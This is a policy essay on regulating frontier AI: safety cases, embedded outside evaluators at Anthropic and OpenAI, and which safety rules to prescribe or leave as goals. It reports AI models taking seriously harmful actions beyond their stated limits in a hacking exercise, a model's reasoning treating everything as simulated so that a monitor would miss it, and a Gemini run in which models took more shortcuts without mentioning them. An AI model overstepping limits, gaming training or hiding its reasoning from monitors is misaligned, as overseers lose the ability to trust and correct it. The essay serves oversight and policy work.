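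Behaviour also changes with the setting. Anthropic built its own simulation of a similar incident, in which a model could complete the exercise only by going outside its stated limits. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 1% or fewer in AISI's scenarios. Both results may be accurate, but a safety case that quoted only AISI's figure would make the same two models look much safer. A reviewer should therefore ask which setting is closer to actual use.

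Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but says that building tests that represent a model's behaviour in use is an open research problem. Premise 1 failed in practice here because the company had looked for bad behaviour, but not in this situation.

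Safeguards did better than the models. Anthropic found that its newer live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and that the filters on one of its released products would have stopped the three main incidents. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A developer that relies on a safeguard to argue that its model is safe therefore has to show that the safeguard won't make the same mistake as the model.

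### From clean prompts to a billion uses

If a model gives no dangerous answer to *n* independent, realistic prompts, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the earlier rule for failure-free tests.

| Test prompts without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
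| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

To show that a billion uses would have a 95% chance of including no failure, the developer would need to run about 58 billion test prompts without a failure. A service with many users could reach a billion uses quickly, so the test would take longer than the use it was meant to cover.

This is too pessimistic for a harm that only a few users will attempt, because tests are far more informative when they concentrate on dangerous requests. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a weapon, and the developer has tested 30,000 such requests without a failure. A billion uses would include 1,000 of these requests. If those tests support a failure rate of at most one in 10,000, the expected number of failures is at most 0.1.

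But people who want a weapon choose their requests deliberately. They rephrase refused requests, share wording that worked and split a question into harmless-looking parts. If each attempt independently had a one in 10,000 chance of success, someone who automated 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can watch for people who keep trying, but then its safety case depends on the monitoring as well as the model.

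A large number of ordinary records is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work and found no further case as serious as the four it knew about, a rate of about one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to warrant a second look, and few of those can have resembled a hard hacking exercise with the safeguards off. In AISI's exercise, the rate was about one in five. Ladkin and Littlewood's warning about reused operating systems also applies here.

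### Reviewers inside the company

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a model just before release is too late. It points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but it reached much the same objection as the York researchers from a different field.

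Until recently, reviewers mostly worked from what a developer sent them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly brief METR review, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

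Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and can publish its findings without a company veto. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

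OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

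| Review | Access | Who publishes | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's misalignment argument, under the older terms | The internal risk report | METR | Veto or redact |
| METR at Anthropic since October 2026 | Similar to an employee's, for six people | METR | Redact, but not veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Apollo Research, which may also explain the limits on its work | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
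| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, to study alignment tests | Transluce | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but thinks the assessors are credible and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

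A developer's right to redact an evaluator's report matters even when the developer cannot veto its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

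Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the public mostly can't check the support for the conclusion. Many military safety cases are also mostly closed to the public, but secrecy matters less there because the customer can read everything and refuse the equipment. METR can read a great deal, but its main power is to publish.

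These arrangements supply some of the challenge that the Nimrod safety case lacked. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, METR read the reports, and it read them closely enough to find a miscounted survey answer. Being on site should also help reviewers notice when a document is wrong, for example if it describes monitoring that the developer has not switched on.

Six weeks is probably long enough for the reviewers at OpenAI to judge a set of tests, but not to see whether the company fixes the weaknesses those tests reveal. A narrow scope could also cause trouble. Each of the four assessors is studying its own part, so somebody needs to keep a single list of unresolved risks that the company's directors or a regulator can ask about.

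## Which AI safety requirements should be prescribed, and which left as goals?

Legislators can reasonably prescribe incident reports and access for outside evaluators, because these will stay useful as models change and an inspector can largely check them. They should set only goals for alignment training and most details of testing, because developers are still finding out which methods work. Security controls and a ban on penalising a model's written reasoning fall in between, so they suit a rule that approves one method but lets a developer justify another.

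### When each type of rule works

The National Academies committee that sorted rules into four types concluded that a regulator should choose among them based on the hazard, the industry and the regulator's own abilities. Pipelines are one example of how these factors affect the choice.

Engineers understand how steel pipes corrode from the outside, and a low-voltage current prevents this corrosion under a wide range of conditions, so the US and Canadian regulators require the current. Whether a pipe bursts depends on the steel, the thickness of the wall and how the maker joined it. The US regulator therefore sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and leaves those choices to the designer. The risk of somebody hitting a pipe with a digger depends on who lives and works nearby. Operators must join a scheme that people call before they dig, but each must also write its own programme for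 preventing damage.

| Type of rule | Suits | Tends to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A well-understood hazard, with a remedy that works at nearly every company | Companies differ widely or better methods appear |
| Performance-based | A measurable result that is closely linked to the harm | Companies work to the test |
| Management-based | Complex risks that vary from site to site | The plan becomes paperwork, or the regulator cannot judge it |
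| General duty or liability | Backing up other rules | The harm is larger than the company could ever pay for |

The committee warns that a list like this is only a starting point, because the details of a rule can matter as much as its type. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90%. The rule was performance-based, but most engine makers could meet it only with catalytic converters, so at first it worked much like a requirement to install them.

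A management-based rule also needs a regulator whose inspectors have time to talk to workers and watch what they do. British inspectors spend days on a visit doing this, and the British and Norwegian regulators have relatively large staffs for fewer than 500 facilities. The US offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they often visit several in a day with a checklist.

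Frontier AI has few developers, fast-changing technology and poorly understood risks. Under the committee's criteria, these conditions favour management-based rules, which is mostly what legislators have chosen. But the committee also found little systematic research on which type of rule works where, so its criteria are informed but untested judgements.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues reach a similar answer for AI. They would make a requirement specific only if people understand the risk and know what behaviour reduces it. They see more reason for detail when companies need legal certainty and, often, when companies' interests conflict with the public's. They also say that who should write the detail depends on who has the expertise and who can update it fastest.

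They apply these tests to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They think rules on reporting and on labelling AI-generated content can already be quite specific, and labelling rules can borrow from standards in other fields. They would make security rules moderately specific, and for now would keep requirements for safety frameworks, evaluations, misuse prevention and checks on training data abstract.

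One proposal for frontier AI would have legislators first require developers to keep risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent outsiders would closely monitor how developers did this, perhaps with some officials permanently based in the developers' offices. Meanwhile, governments would urgently build expertise. The rules would probably become more specific as good practice emerged.

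History only partly supports that sequence. The US pipeline regulator followed it, adding detail to its broad management rules after concerns about some operators' safety. But US nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented major accidents and companies found them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear technology, unlike AI, came from the military, so the first regulators knew more about it than industry did.

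### Who gains from a vague principle?

The main objection to starting with principles is that AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. If the law requires only that risk be "acceptable", the developer decides what that means, runs the tests and writes the argument that the risk is acceptable. The regulator may be unable to show when that argument is wrong. The developer can then do roughly what it would have done anyway, but with official approval.

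According to the National Academies, New Zealand's flexible performance standards for buildings were so vague that regulators struggled to ensure anyone met them, and enforcement failed.

Schuett and colleagues accept both parts of the objection, assuming that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise. They reply that judging a company's practices is easier than writing detailed rules for them, and that a company willing to exploit a principle would also look for loopholes in a rule. They admit that it is unclear whether the conflict of interest favours principles or rules.

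The first part of the reply is often true. METR's reviewers could find a miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's risk report without knowing how to write a better law. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build expertise, since its exercise exposed behaviour that Anthropic's own audits had missed. But a regulator may need years to recruit people who can enforce a principle that legislators can pass in a day.

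Regulators should start with specific rules wherever an inspector needs little expertise to check compliance. Schuett and colleagues already accept this for reporting. The same reasoning applies to record-keeping and access for evaluators, and these rules would give the regulator information it needs to judge arguments later.

### Four questions for a proposed rule

The conditions above reduce to four questions about any technique a legislator wants to require. Has anyone shown that it reduces harm? How soon will it become outdated? Can an inspector check compliance? Could the regulator instead judge a developer's argument that its system is safe?

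A technique that works, goes out of date slowly and is easy to check is a good candidate for prescription. If it fails on one of those points, a goal is usually better, provided the regulator can judge a developer's argument that it has met the goal. If no technique is proven and the regulator could not judge such an argument, a legislator can still require records and outside access, which at least help people learn what works.

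| Requirement | Shown to reduce harm? | How fast will it date? | Can an inspector check it? | Could the regulator judge an argument? | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Not directly | Slowly | Deadlines easily, missing reports with difficulty | Not needed | Prescribe |
| Evaluator access | Not yet | Slowly | Yes | Only with evaluators' help | Prescribe minimum terms |
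| Security controls | Many are proven in ordinary computing | It varies | Mostly | Yes, with help from security agencies | Approved method |
| A named alignment training method | Only in some tests | Quickly | Its use, but not its quality | Partly, from audits | Goal |
| A fixed evaluation protocol | No | Quickly | Yes | Partly | Goal, plus compulsory records and unseen tests |
| No penalties on written reasoning | One training run suggests it protects evidence | Unclear | Only with access to training code | Partly | Approved method |

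### Incident reporting

Incident reporting has the strongest case for prescription. Schuett and colleagues think that governments already know roughly what information to ask for and that developers have reasons to withhold it, such as protecting intellectual property. Reports of near misses would also help a regulator write better rules.

A legislator can still define an incident badly. California's definition largely did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because nobody was injured. A very broad definition could overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports, and companies that fear lawsuits may describe their failures less frankly. An inspector can easily spot a late report but may never learn about an incident that nobody reported.

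Two separate reporting channels would reduce these problems. Serious incidents would go to the regulator by a fixed deadline, and near misses would go to a confidential system run by another organization. In the US, a government statistics bureau runs the offshore regulator's near-miss system.

A law could safely require AI developers to accept reports of flaws from outsiders and protect the people who make them, but it should not set one publication deadline for every flaw. For ordinary software, companies commonly protect people who report a flaw and let them publish it after a set number of days, which encourages a quick repair. A flaw in an AI model may have no known repair, and publishing it might then mainly help attackers.

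### Evaluator access

A law that requires access for evaluators doesn't need to specify which test is best, so it should remain useful as testing methods change. It also gives the regulator expert help in judging safety arguments. Compliance is a simple question of whether the evaluators received the access the law requires.

Nobody has shown that such access prevents accidents, and evaluators could leak a model or valuable research. There may also not be enough qualified evaluators, and a developer that chooses its own might prefer lenient ones. The US offshore regulator found it hard to hire specialists, so it made operators pay independent auditors to review their safety management. It then needed staff who could judge both the auditors and the bodies that accredit them.

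The law should therefore set the terms of an evaluation that developers have most reason to weaken. It should guarantee evaluators a minimum level of access, the right to publish their conclusions and the right to list what the company made them leave out. It should leave the topics open so that evaluators can follow up whatever looks wrong when they arrive.

### Security controls

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can remove the model's protections and use it for a fraction of what it cost to train. Many controls against theft, such as encryption and limits on staff access, come from ordinary computer security. Governments also have an unusual advantage here, because their security agencies know more about attacks by foreign states than many AI companies do.

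Security therefore suits detailed rules better than alignment does. But Schuett and colleagues note that good controls depend on how each company has built its systems, and that nobody yet knows which AI-specific attacks will prove practical. A list of compulsory controls could force a company to spend money on the wrong defence. The EU's Code addresses this by naming a measure for each objective and allowing substitutes, which seems about right.

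### Named alignment training methods

A law could require a named training method, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This would set a minimum for careless developers. An inspector could confirm from training records that a developer had used the method, but not that it had worked.

The best safety method also changes. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers had relied on human feedback to make models refuse harmful requests, while newer research suggested that intervening in a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be more effective. A rule requiring the old method would give developers less reason to invest in the new one.

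An experiment at Anthropic shows how a reasonable legislator could choose the wrong method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models, partly by measuring how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas.

- Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on the test, but not its results on separate audits.
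- Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.
- Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. So did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

Most legislators would probably have required the first method, since practising on dangerous situations seems the obvious way to prepare for them. Few would have thought to require training a model to give other people advice. A developer could have followed a rule requiring the first method, reported a better score and sold a model that behaved no better elsewhere.

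One company ran these experiments on its own older models, so they do not show that advice or stories would work for everyone. That uncertainty is a reason to keep all these methods out of the law.

The result does support a narrower rule. If a developer cites an audit as evidence that its model is well aligned, it should have to disclose whether it trained the model on cases similar to those in the audit. An inspector would need to see the training data to check this, but would not need to know which training method is best.

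### Fixed evaluation protocols

If every developer had to run the same evaluation in the same way, outsiders could compare the results, and no company could choose an easy test. Testing also has wide support among specialists. Schuett and colleagues cite a survey of 51 specialists in AI safety and governance, 98% of whom agreed that developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities.

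There is agreement that AI models should be tested, but not on a single protocol for testing them. A model's score depends heavily on the prompts, tools and extra training that testers give it, and the best combination varies between models. A protocol written for last year's models could therefore make a new one look less capable than it is. The developer's staff usually know how to get the most out of their own model.

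Developers can also learn from a published protocol what to train for. Kutasov and colleagues' first result is a warning, because scores improved without a matching improvement on the audits. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since staff who want a good result may include many similar cases in the training data. Schuett and colleagues give Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of a company deliberately gaming a rule. A further difficulty arises if the model recognises that it is being tested.

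The regulator could keep some tests secret, which would make them harder to train for, but they would still go out of date. A better rule would let the developer choose the main test protocol but require it to test before certain decisions, such as release or wide internal use. The developer would also have to record how many attempts it made and what tools it gave the model, and let the regulator or an independent evaluator run tests the developer had not seen.

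The third requirement addresses the risk that a developer will test too gently. If outsiders get the model to do much more than the developer did, the regulator has a specific reason to reject the developer's argument.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. If developers penalise a model during training for writing that it plans to cheat on a task, the model might learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

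Google reported such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

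This is a good argument for a ban. The penalty damaged the evidence that developers and evaluators use to find other problems, and if the developer had counted only open discussion, it would have had little reason to notice the damage. A ban also leaves developers free to use any other training method, so a mistaken ban would usually do less harm than a mistaken order to use a particular technique.

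The evidence is still limited to one accident at one company. A ban would also be hard to define. Training that rewards only final answers can still change how a model reasons, so a legislator would have to decide which indirect effects count. Some developers may have a decent reason to penalize a model's reasoning, for example if users can see it and it sometimes contains dangerous instructions, although the developers could hide it instead. Readable reasoning is also not a complete safeguard, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

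Enforcement would require access to the training code. Google did not intend to apply its penalty, so a written promise from a developer would not be enough.

### Approved codes of practice

The Health and Safety Executive's *Innovation in regulation* (2017) describes British safety law as mainly goal-setting, on the principle that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it. Approved codes of practice recommend practical methods for meeting the goals, but those methods are not compulsory.

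Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the regulator can approve a code with a minister's consent. A company that follows the code has done enough to comply on the matters it covers. Departing from the code is not itself an offence. But if a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow a relevant part, the court will find against the company on that point unless the company shows that it met the legal requirement in another way.

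Suppose a safety code for cliff owners approved a one-metre rail with mesh that children cannot crawl under. An owner who did not want to study cliff safety could install it and stop worrying about compliance. Another could move the path inland instead, but would have to be ready to show that this protected walkers properly.

The National Academies ask whether the company or the government should have to prove that a substitute is as good as the required method. For AI, the developer should have to prove this, since it has the model, the data and most of the expertise. This partly answers the objection about vague principles, because a regulator that finds a developer's argument unclear can insist on the approved method.

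The committee warns that assessing substitutes is expensive in a large industry, but the frontier AI industry is small for now. If each of the 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit proposed one substitute a year, the regulator would have only 16 to assess annually.

The Health and Safety Executive can also exempt companies from fixed requirements if this does not compromise health and safety. For 12 months, it let the gas company SGN supply the Scottish town of Oban with gas outside the permitted range for the Wobbe Index, a measure of the heat a gas delivers through a burner. The trial was meant to show whether the gas caused problems such as more carbon monoxide, and to help decide whether to change the national limits. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer try a new method on one model and report the results.

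### A draft rule on written reasoning

The rule below applies this design to the evidence from Google. The numbers and deadlines are illustrative.

1. **Goal.** A developer must not train a frontier model in a way that makes its written reasoning a less reliable record of what it does.
2. **Approved method.** A developer complies with the goal if it takes all these steps:
   - It gives no reward or penalty for the content of written reasoning.
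   - Someone outside the training team checks the code for this before each major run.
   - Before and after the run, it collects 500 cases in which the model took a shortcut, identified without using the reasoning, and counts how many the model failed to mention.
   - If the unmentioned share rises by more than five percentage points, it investigates and corrects the cause before using the reasoning as evidence of safety.
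3. **Departure.** A developer may use another method if it notifies the regulator 30 days before training and shows that the method will meet the goal at least as well. The regulator may refuse.
4. **Accidents.** A developer that discovers an accidental reward or penalty must report it within 15 days.
5. **Expiry.** Approval of the method ends after 12 months unless the regulator renews it.

The five-point limit allows for chance. If the true share stays at about 11%, two samples of 500 will usually differ by less than four points. The 25-point rise in Google's run would be obvious, but a true rise of exactly five points would trigger an investigation only about half the time. Collecting 500 cases is harder when a model behaves well. If it takes a shortcut in one task out of 100, the developer must run about 50,000 tasks, and might reasonably propose a different measurement.

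Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model in training when its reasoning contains instructions for making a weapon. The regulator would probably ask why the developer can't hide the reasoning from users instead. If the developer has a good answer, it could train a small model with the penalty and report whether the model took more shortcuts that don't appear in its reasoning. The regulator might then allow the penalty for one larger model if the developer repeats the measurement.

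The draft would not stop a developer from switching to a model that does not reason in readable text, which would leave no written record to protect. A legislator who wants to prevent that would need a separate rule, which would be much more burdensome if unreadable reasoning turned out to work better.

The expiry date matters because an approved method can quickly become the only one anyone uses. Companies like the certainty, and their lawyers will rarely advise them to defend a different method to the regulator when they could follow the approved one. When approval lapses, developers have to justify their methods directly until the regulator approves a new one, which gives both developers and the regulator a reason to keep the approved method current.

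### What the regulator would need

The regulator would need legal power to inspect training code and records, and to stop a training run that departs from the approved method without permission. It would need its own set of tasks with tempting shortcuts that developers had not seen, because developers could otherwise train their models to mention only the familiar shortcuts. It would also need a secure way to handle company secrets.

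The hardest part would be finding staff to read the code that assigns rewards and to judge whether an experiment on a small model is good evidence about a large one. The US pipeline regulator has struggled to hire and keep specialists, partly because private companies pay more, and the pay gap is probably wider in AI. Independent evaluators could do some of the work, but an official should make the final decision on any departure from a requirement.

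Canada's pipeline regulator told the National Academies that one audit of an operator's management systems could take nearly a year. An AI developer might release several models in that time. The draft's 30-day limit is realistic only if the regulator already knows the developer's systems, which is a good reason to base some of the regulator's staff at the developer.

A regulator without enough staff to assess developers' arguments for departing from the approved method would have to refuse them all, which would make the method compulsory, or accept them all, which would leave developers to decide for themselves. If a government cannot yet pay for the staff, it should start with the reporting and access rules, and at first use the approved method only for basic security, where its own agencies can judge a substitute.
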